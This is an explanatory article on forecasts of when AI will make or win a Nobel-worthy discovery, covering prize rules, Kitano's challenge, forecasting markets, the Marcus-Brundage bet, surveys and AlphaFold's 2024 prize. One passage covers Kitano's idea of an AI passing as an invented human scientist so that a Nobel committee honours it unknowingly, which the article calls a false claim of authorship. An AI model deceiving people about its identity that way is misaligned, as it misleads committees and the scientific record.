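# Forecasts of AI making a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery

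## What would count as an AI making a Nobel-worthy discovery?

A Nobel-worthy discovery by artificial intelligence (AI) would be scientific work by a computer system that is of the standard that wins Nobel Prizes. The prizes in physics, chemistry, and physiology or medicine are the best-known awards in the natural sciences. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but the Fields Medal has a similar standing. Both awards are convenient yardsticks for AI because people who cannot judge the research still know roughly what the awards mean. The Japanese systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano made such a discovery a research goal for AI in 2016. Since then, forecasting platforms, AI companies and individual scientists have predicted when it will happen.

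A Nobel-worthy discovery is a finding in physics, chemistry or medicine that informed judges would rank with work that has won a Nobel Prize, even if it never wins one. A Fields-level result is a mathematical result comparable to work that earns the Fields Medal.

The forecast dates are hard to compare because forecasters often have different events in mind. They may mean when an AI system makes the discovery, when scientists credit the system with it, or when a committee gives a prize for it, either to the system or to the people who built or ran it.

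An AI could make a Nobel-worthy discovery years before it is credited with it, and without ever winning the prize. Suppose that in 2031 an AI system at a university hospital picks out a puzzle about why certain nerve cells survive in Parkinson's disease. It designs the experiments, directs the laboratory robots and finds the protective mechanism. The two researchers who run the system publish the result under their own names and mention the software in the methods section. In 2036 a historian reads the system's logs, and neurologists begin to credit the machine with the finding. A drug based on it works, and in 2045 the two researchers receive the Nobel Prize in medicine. The forecast "an AI will make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2035" would then be right, but "an AI will win a Nobel Prize by 2050" may well turn out wrong.

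A prize can also involve AI without crediting it as a discoverer, as when the makers of AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, shared the 2024 chemistry prize.

### The prize rules

Alfred Nobel's 1895 will gave one share of his fund "to the person who made the most important discovery or invention" in physics, with similar shares for chemistry and for physiology or medicine. In *AI could soon be making major scientific discoveries*, Cristianini quotes this passage and asks whether "person" could include an AI system, given that the Peace Prize already goes to non-human recipients. Paragraph 4 of the *Special regulations for the award of the Nobel Peace Prize* opens that prize to "institutions and associations", but the science committees have so far chosen only individual people. If they followed the Peace Prize's example, the obvious recipient would be the laboratory or company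 that made the AI system, rather than the system itself.

The rules also allow at most three people to share a science prize, so if dozens of people built an AI system, they could not all be honored. The Local explains that since 1974 the Nobel Foundation's statutes have ruled out posthumous awards, unless a laureate dies between the October announcement and the December ceremony.

Bengt Nordén, a chemist and former chair of the Nobel Committee for Chemistry, said in Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* (October 2025) that a Nobel discovery must be useful, have a rich impact and open a door to further scientific understanding. An AI's finding could meet all three criteria, since they don't depend on who made the discovery. But they take time to apply, because nobody can tell at publication what further understanding a result will lead to. This is one reason prizes usually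 come years after the work.

The Fields Medal has a stricter timetable. According to the International Mathematical Union's *Fields Medal* page, the medal is awarded every four years at the International Congress of Mathematicians, to at least two and preferably four people. Candidates must not have turned 40 before January 1 of the Congress year. *2026 Fields Medals Awarded to 4 of World's Top Mathematicians* (Duong and Sumner, 2026) reports that the latest winners received their medals in Philadelphia on July 23, 2026. The next medals are due in 2030, so a forecast that an AI will win one in 2028 would be wrong regardless of the quality of the AI's mathematics.

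The Fields Medal also recognises "the promise of future achievement", which has no obvious meaning for a program that its makers may replace within months. The International Mathematical Union, which awards it, also gives the Chern Medal, and the *Statutes for the Chern Medal Award* explicitly limit that award to "living, natural persons", regardless of age.

### Kitano's Nobel Turing Challenge

In *Artificial Intelligence to Win the Nobel Prize and Beyond*, Kitano (2016) proposed building an AI system that could make major biomedical discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. He called this a "grand challenge", a hard public goal meant to advance a research field. His models were IBM Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov and RoboCup, a robot football contest he had helped found.

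The English paper sets no date, but a Japanese companion article from March 2016 gives 2050, the same year by which RoboCup's robots are meant to beat the human world champions. Kitano later proposed the goal to the Japanese government's Moonshot research programme. In his submission, which appears with a translation of the Japanese article in Kitano, Kobayashi and colleagues' *Proposals from Visionary Council*, he says he set a date because a deadline makes it clearer how to set milestones. The year 2050 therefore began as a deadline for engineers, and reading it as a forecast gives it more precision than Kitano claimed.

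The best-known wording comes from Kitano's *Nobel Turing Challenge* (2021), which aims to develop "AI Scientists" that carry out research autonomously, make major discoveries "and win a Nobel Prize by 2050". The 2016 version required only a discovery worthy of the prize. In the 2021 paper, however, Kitano calls the prize a symbol of the level he wants and says that the value lies in machines that make discoveries continuously, so one lucky discovery would not be enough. The system must also choose its research topics strategically and explain in publications what it found, how it reasoned and why the result matters.

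By October 2023 the organisers had returned to the more modest wording. WASP, a Swedish research programme that hosted a workshop on the challenge, describes the goal as "Nobel-quality scientific discoveries", which AI systems would make "highly autonomously" by 2050 at a level at least comparable to the best human scientists. This wording does not require a prize. Whether the Nobel Turing Challenge has succeeded therefore depends on which wording is used.

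### The human limits and the proposed cycle

Kitano argues for building such a machine because of what human researchers cannot do, especially in biology. In 2016 he estimated that more than a million papers were published each year, far more than anyone can read. In his later talk in *AI as a Scientist*, he raises the figure for biomedicine to over two million.

The papers themselves have gaps. Kitano gives the example of a sentence from a yeast study stating that a certain protein carries a molecular complex out of the cell nucleus. The sentence omits where the complex goes and whether every form of it leaves. A biologist fills in these details from memory and may get them wrong. Doctors and biologists also sort disease into coarse categories that are better suited to conversation than to describing the disease accurately. Kitano cites a survey of rare diseases in which almost 40 percent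 of initial diagnoses were wrong. He adds that reasoning in words introduces a general bias. He also describes a "minority report" problem. If 997 papers agree and three do not, the three may be mistakes or the first sign of something new, and hardly anyone has time to find out which.

The 2021 paper adds social limits to the cognitive ones. A precise model of a cell needs measurements of almost every interaction inside it, and few groups will spend years on measurements that produce no striking result of their own. These limits make it plausible that people overlook discoveries, but they give little indication of how many of those discoveries are Nobel-worthy.

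The remedy is a loop in which software first extracts statements from papers and databases and stores them, treating each as fallible because the literature contains errors and even fabrications. The software then uses the stored statements to generate hypotheses in bulk. It checks these against existing data, and robots test those that need an experiment. Hypotheses that survive are added to the store and help generate new ones. The system also records rejected hypotheses and reopens them if an assumption behind the rejection changes.

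Kitano proposes that when a new result conflicts with the store, the system should split the store into two internally consistent versions and keep both. The system would merge them if later data showed that both hold under different conditions, or drop one if the data ruled it out.

Parts of the loop existed before the challenge. The computer scientist Ross King and his colleagues built two "robot scientists", Adam and Eve. Adam formed and tested hypotheses about yeast enzymes whose genes nobody had identified. Eve screened existing drugs against neglected tropical diseases and identified a compound from cancer research as a candidate malaria drug. Kitano grants that both robots were automated but not autonomous, since humans had designed the problem and the procedure in detail. He also cites an analysis of more than 1,600 papers, which found that commercially available robots could already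 carry out 86 to 89 percent of the experimental protocols in those papers.

### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy is the share of a research project, from choosing the question to judging the result, that the AI carries out without human direction. Kitano expects automation to rise first and autonomy to follow. At the lowest level of autonomy, AI is a tool for isolated tasks such as classifying images. The robot scientists Adam and Eve are one level higher because they carry out long procedures that people have planned in advance. A semi-autonomous system receives a question from a person and works out the method itself. For example, Kitano suggests asking it to find protocols that turn one given type of cell into another, but he thinks "cure cancer" would be too abstract, at least at first. A highly autonomous system decides what to investigate.

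Even then, Kitano doubts that the system can be fully autonomous, because its owner's intentions will influence how it runs. He also assigns the intellectual property to the human researchers because they decide to run the system, monitor it and take responsibility for the outcome. On his account, people would therefore keep much of the credit for a discovery a machine made.

The initiative requires the AI to work "fully or highly autonomously", according to Scientific American. Yolanda Gil, an AI researcher at the University of Southern California who helped to start the challenge, takes this to mean that the system decides which questions to answer, experiments to run and data to analyse. Her interpretation is clearer, but it doesn't settle whether a system is highly autonomous in borderline cases, such as when a person names the disease and the machine does everything else. Two forecasters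 could agree about every technical detail of the next twenty years and still give dates a decade apart because they classify such cases differently.

### Can a machine search instead of asking the right question?

When Kitano presented the idea, many scientists asked whether AI could have the intuition to ask the right question. He replied in 2016 that asking the right question matters only because time and money are limited. He argued that researchers have to choose what to study because they have only one career, whereas a machine that explored every question would eventually reach the right one.

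One of Kitano's arguments for this is that lucky accidents are really searches outside the usual range. The work on plastics that conduct electricity, which won the 2000 chemistry prize, began when an intern in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory used far too much of a chemical and a thin film formed. A machine that routinely tried extreme concentrations would have produced the same film. Kitano also points to the history of AI, where a standard 1963 book dismissed brute-force search as hopeless for all but trivial problems, but massive computation later won at chess. Cristianini gives better evidence, from science itself. Systematic screening by humans led to the malaria drug artemisinin and the early antibiotic prontosil, and both discoveries led to Nobel Prizes.

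Kitano describes a "horizon problem" in which some great discoveries depend on a series of earlier results that looked unimportant when they appeared. A scientist who always pursues the most promising line will stop before reaching such a discovery, but a search that ignores apparent value can reach it.

The comparison with games is weaker than it looks. Go has around 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions, and AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, did not search them all. It used neural networks to predict which moves were worth examining and to estimate who was winning. This learned judgement about where to look is closer to the scientific intuition that Kitano hoped to make obsolete. Kitano himself lists three ways science is harder than a game: the space of hypotheses may be infinite, scientific descriptions are often vague or wrong, and an experiment takes far more resources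 than checking a move. He believes engineers can manage all three.

Choosing which hypotheses to test will probably be hard. The page for Kitano's talk describes an automated loop that turns billions of hypotheses into millions of experiments and thousands of discoveries, so only about one hypothesis in a thousand would reach the laboratory. King's newer robot scientist, Genesis, is to run 1,000 experimental cycles a day once fully operational, according to the programme of OIST's *4th Nobel Turing Challenge Initiative Workshop*. At one hypothesis per cycle, a single machine would need about 2,700 years to test a billion hypotheses.

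In his 2016 Japanese article, Kitano conceded that generating hypotheses purely at random would be too inefficient, and that the designers must set some restriction, which amounts to deciding what cannot happen in this world. In his 2021 paper, he proposes starting with molecular mechanisms in biology, where hypotheses have a standard form. These restrictions are sensible, but whoever sets them is indirectly choosing the questions.

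Judgement is also needed at the end of the search, to recognise which results matter. Grove (2026) interviewed several laureates for *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?*. Stefan Hell, who shared the 2014 chemistry prize, told him that a discoverer "has to recognise what is worthwhile and what isn't", and compared those who fail to do so with the Vikings, who reached America and changed nothing. Omar Yaghi, a 2025 chemistry laureate, expects AI to produce so many results that asking the right questions will become harder than finding answers. The discovery of conducting plastics fits Hell's view fairly well, because the intern's mistake produced a film and Shirakawa saw that it was worth pursuing. If a machine had produced the same film among ten thousand other results and a chemist had picked it out, it would be hard to say that the machine alone had made the discovery.

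Exhaustive search can therefore partly replace choosing a good question, mainly where hypotheses have a regular form and tests are easy to run. Elsewhere, the system needs a way to judge which questions matter, either learned in training or supplied by a person.

### A laureate in disguise

The "Turing" in the Nobel Turing Challenge refers to Alan Turing's test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. In 2016 Kitano distinguished his challenge from that test because he wanted superhuman ability and saw little use in imitation. He later brought the test back as a sort of final criterion. His slides *Creating the Engine of Scientific Discovery* describe a Nobel committee that gives an AI system the prize "without noticing it is an AI system, not a human scientist". By 2021 he had softened this, and the challenge would count as practically achieved once the committee had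 to guard against confusion about who the potential recipients were.

As an example of how this might happen, he cites Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, whose work people took seriously although nobody had met the author. A developer could create a similar persona for an AI system, with publications and an ORCID iD, a number that identifies a researcher in databases.

Under the Nobel rules, an invented scientist could become a laureate only by mistake. In a partial precedent, the 2011 medicine committee chose Ralph Steinman, unaware that he had died three days before the announcement, and the foundation let the award stand. But unlike an invented scientist, Steinman was a real person who had been eligible until his death. Someone would also have to collect the medal and the money, and using a human stand-in would turn the experiment into a false claim of authorship.

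The disguise also conflicts with Kitano's goal of making discoveries at scale, because a biologist nobody has met who publishes hundreds of discoveries a year would attract suspicion. He does not explain how anyone outside the committee would learn that it had been fooled. The hidden laureate dramatises the goal well enough, but it would not work as a test for settling a forecast.

### The challenge since 2020

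The initiative has mostly taken the form of workshops. The first was in London in 2020, according to the schedule for the 2023 meeting (WASP, 2024). Nobel laureates joined AI researchers at the 2023 meeting, held at Rånäs Castle near Stockholm, according to Chalmers' *Nobel laureates and AI experts come together to shape the future*. In his abstract for the fourth workshop, held in Tokyo in February 2024, King counted around a hundred robot scientists worldwide. He noted that most of their builders wanted to optimise a product and had no theory to improve, and that most of the machines had not conclusively been shown to save time or money over human science. Academic Jobs' *Indo-Japan AI for Science* reports that participants in a 2025 Indo-Japanese workshop in Tokyo published their conclusions in April 2026. Kitano's team has also set up an automated laboratory at the Okinawa Institute of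 Science and Technology to carry out the experimental part of the loop.

The meetings have left basic questions open, including whether an AI scientist needs human-like general intelligence and who would pay for a prize for machines. Kitano has kept the date at 2050, which is the year given in *Interview with Hiroaki Kitano Featured in The Observer*, a notice from his laboratory, Sony CSL. King, his fellow organiser, thinks it could happen sooner.

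## When do forecasters expect it, and what exactly were they asked?

Forecasts of the first Nobel Prize for an AI range from the end of this decade to beyond 2199. The main public forecast is *When will an AI win a Nobel prize for the first time?* (2022) on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. Its community prediction is a median of their forecasts, weighted toward recent ones.

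On Manifold, traders bet play money, and a market's price can be read as a probability. In one market, they bet on whether an AI will get a Nobel Prize before 2050. In another, *AI: Major scientific discovery by 2030*, they bet on the discovery itself. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of US adults and the staff of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

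| Source and wording | Event | Date of reading | Forecasters | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: "When will an AI win a Nobel prize for the first time?" | Prize | Early 2025 | 67 | Median December 2045; middle half 2031 to 2141; 18.7% after 2199 |
| Metaculus: same question | Prize | July 2025 | 69 | Median June 2039; middle half November 2029 to 2081; 13.6% after 2199 |
| Metaculus: same question | Prize | By November 2025 | 70 | Median December 2041; middle half June 2030 to 2088 |
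| Manifold: "Will an AI get a Nobel Prize before 2050?" | Prize | April 2025 | Not listed | 29% |
| Manifold: major scientific discovery by 2030, of Nobel rank | Discovery | Probably before October 2024 | 49 | 86% |
| Sacher and colleagues: AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | Ability to make the discovery | August 2026 | 1,334 Anthropic staff | 91% |
| Sacher and colleagues: same question | Ability to make the discovery | August 2026 | Half of a sample of 10,980 US adults | 39% |

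None of these forecasts is about when scientists will credit an AI with a discovery.

### The Metaculus dates

The Metaculus median moved six and a half years earlier during the first half of 2025, while the number of forecasters rose from 67 to 69. By November, the median had moved two and a half years later. Because there are so few forecasters and recent forecasts get extra weight, a handful of users can shift the date by years. A shift therefore doesn't necessarily reflect progress in AI.

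The July 2025 forecast also has an odd shape. It gives a 25 percent chance that an AI wins by late November 2029, a period with only five rounds of prizes, and a 13.6 percent chance that none wins before 2200. Only about 11 percent falls between 2081 and 2199. A mix of people who expect the prize fairly soon and people who think it will never happen would produce roughly this pattern, and a median of 2039 doesn't describe either group very well.

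Forecasters may disagree partly because some read "win" loosely enough to include a prize for the people who ran the system. Such a prize is much easier to imagine by 2029 because it needs no change in the rules. Metaculus evidently did not count the 2024 chemistry prize for AlphaFold's makers, since the question stayed open afterwards.

### Why Manifold's price is weak evidence

Metaculus and Manifold disagreed in early 2025. The Metaculus median of December 2045 implies slightly more than a 50 percent chance of an AI winning before 2050, while Manifold's traders put the chance at 29 percent. There are two reasons not to rely on the Manifold figure.

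Prediction markets on distant prizes often attract few traders. Manifold's *Will a Nobel prize be awarded for the invention of AGI before 2050?* concerns artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. It had 15 traders when its price was 26 percent, and one commenter had staked a single unit of the site's currency. New users receive 1,000 units, so one newcomer could probably move such a price a long way.

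The other problem is that traders must wait decades for a payout. Suppose that in April 2025 a trader was certain that no AI would win before 2050. Buying "no" cost 71 units for a payout of 100, a gain of 41 percent, or about 1.4 percent a year over almost 25 years. The trader could earn more by finding a small error in a market that closes next month, so a wrong price on a distant event can persist even when people notice it.

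In the comments on Manifold's *Will Eliezer Yudkowsky ever win a Nobel Prize?*, a market about a writer known for his warnings about AI, one trader mocked betting on "far-off paltry returns". Another replied that Manifold's loans made waiting six months equivalent to waiting 1,000 years. Loans help because traders can use the borrowed currency elsewhere. But traders still have to expect the site to exist in 2050 and to settle the question as they understand it.

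The market that priced a discovery by 2030 at 86 percent did not define "Nobel Prize worth work," though its creator ruled out obscure theorems and technical tasks. Traders argued over whether AlphaFold already counted, and one asked for clearer rules for settling the question. The 86 percent may therefore partly reflect traders' guesses about how the creator would rule.

### From a discovery date to a prize date

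The award lag is the number of years between a discovery and its prize. Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research*, a Nature report from September 2023, puts the average lag over the previous decade at 30 years in chemistry and 26 in medicine. Almost half of laureates now wait more than 20 years.

The wait between a discovery and its Nobel Prize used to be shorter. According to *The Nobel Prize delay* (2014), about 11 percent of physics prizes before 1940 came more than 20 years after the discovery, compared with about 60 percent after 1985. The share rose from 15 to 52 percent in chemistry and from 24 to 49 percent in medicine. Averages over the whole history of the prizes are therefore too low for a forecast. *Measuring the Potential of Scientific Literature* (2025) gives average waits of 18.2 years for physics, 16.0 for chemistry and 16.7 for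 medicine, but the average prize in its data dates from the early 1970s.

Some discoveries win a Nobel Prize quickly. Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna shared the 2020 chemistry prize eight years after developing CRISPR–Cas9, a tool for editing genes.

A forecast of the prize has to combine the discovery date, the award lag and the chance that the Nobel authorities ever accept an AI as a laureate. If the rules are independent of the timing, then:

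P(an AI wins by year T) = P(the rules admit an AI) × P(discovery year + award lag ≤ T)

Suppose two chemists both expect the first Nobel-worthy discovery by an AI in 2030. One thinks the committee will act as quickly as it did for CRISPR and expects a prize in 2038. The other assumes the recent average delay for chemistry and expects the prize in 2060. Their forecasts for the prize are 22 years apart, even though they expect the discovery in the same year.

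The rules can matter even more than the lag. Cristianini lists legal personhood among the obstacles to an AI laureate. Suppose both chemists think there is a 40 percent chance that the Nobel authorities will ever allow one. Then neither has a median date for the prize, because both think an AI will probably never win it. On Metaculus they would have to place their medians beyond 2199, even though they expect the discovery in 2030.

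The formula makes the early dates in the published forecasts look hard to defend. To win before 2050, an AI must win by October 2049. At the average lag, it would have needed to make its discovery by 2019 in chemistry or by 2023 in medicine. But lags vary widely, and roughly half of laureates wait 20 years or less, so a discovery made in 2029 would have about an even chance of winning by 2049. Even if that discovery were certain, Manifold's 29 percent would require about a 58 percent chance that the rules allow an AI to win by then.

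The Metaculus median forecast is June 2039. The last Nobel Prizes before then come in October 2038, so even a discovery made in 2025 would have to win within 13 years to meet that date. More than half of recent laureates have waited longer. A forecaster could still defend the date by arguing that committees will move faster for AI, or by counting prizes given to people for an AI's work.

AI might also make many such discoveries, in which case the date of the first prize would depend on the quickest award rather than the average one. If AI systems made ten Nobel-worthy discoveries in 2030, and each had an independent one-in-ten chance of winning within ten years, the chance of at least one prize by 2040 would be about 65 percent. But a rule against AI laureates would block all ten. The lag figures are also slightly too optimistic, because they exclude worthy discoveries that never win.

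Forecasters have sometimes overestimated the wait for a Nobel Prize. The Metaculus question *When will a Nobel Prize be awarded for COVID19-related accomplishments?* (citizen, 2021) drew predictions from 30 people, whose combined estimate was August 2027. The medicine committee honoured the work behind the mRNA vaccines in October 2023, almost four years earlier. The prize came very soon after the vaccines arrived, but 18 years after Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published their central finding in 2005. An AI's finding could likewise attract little attention until someone turns it into a treatment.

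### The Marcus–Brundage bet

A Nobel Prize can take decades to be awarded, so a bet that must be settled within a few years needs another way to recognise a Nobel-worthy discovery. On December 30, 2024, Gary Marcus, a scientist and author known for his scepticism about generative AI, made such a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. They list ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, and Brundage wins if AI systems can perform at least eight of them by the end of that year.

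Ordinary adults might manage four of the tasks: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing short biographies and obituaries, and learning an unfamiliar video game. Writing legal briefs and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code need professional skill. The last four tasks are at the limit of human ability: writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, converting mathematical proofs into a form suitable for symbolic verification, and making Nobel-caliber discoveries.

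The Nobel task requires AI systems to make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries" with almost no help from people. They don't have to win a prize, so the lag between a discovery and its award doesn't matter. But the task is stricter than making a Nobel-worthy discovery, because the systems must work almost autonomously and make more than one discovery. The discoveries must also be "paradigm-shifting", while Nobel committees reward useful methods too.

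Brundage wins if AI completes at least eight of the ten tasks, so he can win without the Nobel one. He does need at least one of the three tasks that mention a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel, because the other tasks total only seven.

A panel of judges chosen by mutual agreement will decide the result. They have broad discretion and may take months. They are supposed to ask whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost, with a suggested limit of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. A system can therefore get credit for a task nobody has tried. That makes sense for writing obituaries, but it is hard to see how judges could establish that a Nobel-caliber discovery is feasible without seeing one. They would also have to judge a discovery's importance within months, before other scientists had built on it.

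The loser gives money to a charity the winner chooses: $20,000 if Brundage loses, $2,000 if Marcus does. Brundage therefore needs about a 91 percent chance of winning to break even on average. Marcus's acceptance of the bet is much weaker evidence of what he believes, because anyone who put Brundage's chance below 91 percent would be happy to take Marcus's side. Both men have also promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

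In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning and Brundage 17 percent. Those odds are older than nearly all the AI results of 2025 and 2026. They also reflect the bet's tight deadline and its requirement of eight successes, so they aren't a forecast about the Nobel task.

Marcus's doubts are mostly about reliability. He has argued for years that large language models reproduce patterns in their training data without building a dependable model of the world, and that they therefore invent facts and do poorly on unfamiliar problems. The tasks reflect this concern by ruling out made-up details in the film summary and imaginary cases in the legal briefs. If Marcus is right, a paradigm-shifting discovery should be especially difficult for AI, since it is by definition far from the existing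 literature.

By default, Brundage expects very rapid progress. An optimist can add that discovery may tolerate more errors than legal work, where one made-up case ruins a brief. A system that proposes a thousand hypotheses needs only one to survive testing, which is also Kitano's argument for large-scale search. But if each test is a clinical trial lasting several years, a system that is usually wrong will make little progress.

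### Able to make the discovery, or expected to make it?

Park's Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes the survey that Sacher and colleagues published on October 16, 2026. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, as well as a skilled professional. They were asked to consider only whether this was technically possible, not whether anyone would use AI for the task.

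A person could consistently say that AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and doubt that it will have made one by then, because a laboratory might not give it the equipment or the decisive experiment might take six years. The 91 percent for Anthropic's staff and 39 percent for US adults are shares of people who said yes, not estimates of how likely the discovery is. Someone who considers it only slightly more likely than not could have said yes.

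The polling company Morning Consult questioned the US adults through an online panel that people join voluntarily, and weighted the answers to match the population. Only half of the adults answered for 2030, and the other half answered for 2027. Anthropic polled its own staff and did not weight the results.

Between 12 and 21 percent of public respondents answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the analysis excludes them. If they had been counted as not saying yes, the 39 percent would have been between 31 and 34 percent. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

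Public opinion may be changing quickly. Park reports that when Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September 2026, the share expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen to 44 percent, the largest change in any answer.

Company leaders have made claims about ability too. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel laureate across most relevant fields, could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Intelligence of that kind does not guarantee a discovery. Laureates typically make only one discovery worthy of the prize. By 2022 more than 600 people had won a Nobel Prize in the sciences, and only four of them had won a second: Marie Curie, John Bardeen, Frederick Sanger and Barry Sharpless. Amodei would answer that a company can run millions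 of copies of such a system, so together they could make many discoveries even if each copy rarely made one, though they would still have to wait for experiments.

Ross King, who thinks a machine could reach Kitano's goal before 2050, told Scientific American that it is "almost certain" that AI systems will become good enough to win Nobel Prizes. His claim is about the quality of the science, so it could come true even if the committees never give a machine the prize.

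Two winners of the 2026 medicine prize were more reserved, saying in December that AI can lead to discoveries if researchers use it as a tool and don't rely on it entirely, according to Digital Journal's *AI can be new beginning for science, say Nobel medicine laureates* (2026). On that view, AI would contribute to prizes, but the scientists using it would still be the discoverers.

Most of these people have a stake in the answer. Anthropic sells AI, and its staff benefit if customers and investors expect a lot from it. People who doubted the technology would also be less likely to work there. King and Kitano need funding for automated laboratories, and Marcus has a reputation as a sceptic to protect. Laureates may prefer a future in which scientists stay in charge.

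In the survey, Anthropic's staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do and differed mainly about the future. This is some evidence that the staff don't simply exaggerate. Sacher and colleagues think the two groups' different experience of AI explains much of the gap, which is plausible, since the staff build and use the newest models every day. But agreement about present systems can't rule out bias about future ones, because errors about 2030 are much harder to notice.

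## Did the 2024 Chemistry Nobel for AlphaFold already settle the question?

The 2024 chemistry prize settled forecasts about whether AlphaFold's creators would win a Nobel, but not forecasts about an AI winning a prize or doing research on its own. Two of the winners had built AlphaFold, an AI system that solved a famous problem in biology. People still disagree about whether those two winners or AlphaFold made the discovery, and some forecasting questions are worded too vaguely to determine which answer counts.

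### What AlphaFold 2 does

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Christian Anfinsen, who shared the 1972 chemistry prize, found that the order of the amino acids essentially determines the shape. A computer should therefore be able to work out the shape from the sequence, but there are far too many possible shapes to check. A chain of 100 amino acids can fold into about 10<sup>47</sup> shapes, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024* (2024). Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take years. By 2024 the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, held about 200,000, while biologists had identified more than 200 million protein sequences.

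AlphaFold 2, a neural network that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence and the sequences of related proteins from other species. Comparing these sequences gives clues to the shape, because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to mutate together. One part of the network, the Evoformer, compares the sequences and builds a table of how each pair of amino acids is related in space. Another part turns the table into three-dimensional positions for the atoms. The network feeds its answer back into itself several times to refine it, and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

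DeepMind tested AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest held every two years. The organisers give out the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, or are about to measure, so nobody can look up the answers. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of the protein that the prediction gets right. On the hardest proteins, the best average score was below 40 until 2016 and about 60 in 2018, when an earlier version of AlphaFold led the field. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 reached about 90, which is generally considered to match the accuracy of an experiment.

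*Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median score of 92.4 for AlphaFold across all the proteins. Counting the best of its five permitted attempts, AlphaFold scored above 90 on 58 of 92 domains, the parts of a protein that fold separately. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) gives AlphaFold's median error in the position of the protein's backbone as 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

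The contest's organisers reached a similar conclusion in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021). They judged AlphaFold 2 competitive with experiments on about two-thirds of the targets, and another group scored higher on only four. The organisers called the results a solution to the classical protein folding problem, "at least for single proteins". Progress on complexes of several proteins was small in that round.

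In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi recalled that after the 2018 CASP protein-structure prediction contest, he had expected scores above 90 on most targets to take another ten years. AlphaFold2 reached that level at the next contest, in 2020.

### What people did and what the network did

People chose the problem, designed the network and decided which errors training should penalise. The distances between any three amino acids must form a possible triangle, so the designers made the Evoformer update its table in triangles. The training examples came from the Protein Data Bank, the product of decades of laboratory work. Some also came from the network itself. The team had a trained version predict about 350,000 more structures and added the most confident predictions to the examples for a new network.

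AlphaFold's network learned the rules that lead from a protein's sequence to its shape in training; nobody wrote them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences doubts that the network merely matches patterns, since a typical protein has vastly more possible shapes than the archive of known structures has examples. It thinks the network has probably learned how likely different distances are between pairs of atoms, which is closely connected to the physics of folding. If so, the network found something that would be an achievement for a chemist, although it stores the knowledge as millions of numbers and cannot explain it in a paper.

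People also helped during the contest, which DeepMind entered in the "human" category. Researchers took weekly turns running the system and checking its output. Jumper and colleagues submitted almost all the predictions without manual changes, but they intervened in a few cases. For one target, a transporter protein that can open either inward or outward, the network's five predictions were nearly identical. To get the other shape, the researchers removed the related sequences so that the network would follow known structures in that position, then put 30 sequences back.

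The network did badly on another target, an enzyme of 2,180 amino acids, because it had trained on much shorter pieces. The team predicted sections of the enzyme separately and gave them to the network as templates for the whole. They later retrained the network on longer pieces, and it then did equally well without the templates.

AlphaFold 2 could make predictions with almost no help, but it did not choose the question, plan the research or judge whether it had succeeded.

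### What the Academy rewarded

In its press release, *They cracked the code for proteins' amazing structures* (2024), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced that half the prize went to David Baker of the University of Washington "for computational protein design" and the other half jointly to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind "for protein structure prediction". The Academy wrote that Hassabis and Jumper had "developed an AI model to solve a 50-year-old problem".

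In the scientific background to the prize, the Academy calls the design of AlphaFold 2 "an ingenious piece of neural network engineering" by Jumper, Hassabis and their coworkers, and says it can be viewed as "the first real scientific breakthrough of artificial intelligence". People on either side of the argument could quote the second phrase, because it could mean a breakthrough made by an AI or one made by people working in the field of AI.

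The physics prize, announced a day earlier, is easier to classify because it did not depend on anything a neural network had discovered. John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won it "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks", according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024). Hopfield used the physics of magnetic materials to design a network that can restore a stored image from a distorted copy. Hinton built on that design to make a network that learns the typical features of its examples.

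Physics Today's *Chemistry Nobel honors protein design and modeling* (2024) links the chemistry prize to that year's physics prize, since Hassabis and Jumper used the kind of method that the physics laureates, Hopfield and Hinton, had helped to develop. Some physicists objected that Hopfield and Hinton's work had little to do with physics. Fortune's *Google DeepMind leaders Hassabis and Jumper win Nobel Prize for chemistry* (2024) describes the chemistry prize as much clearer, a reward for developing "a specific AI tool".

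### Was AlphaFold a discoverer or an instrument?

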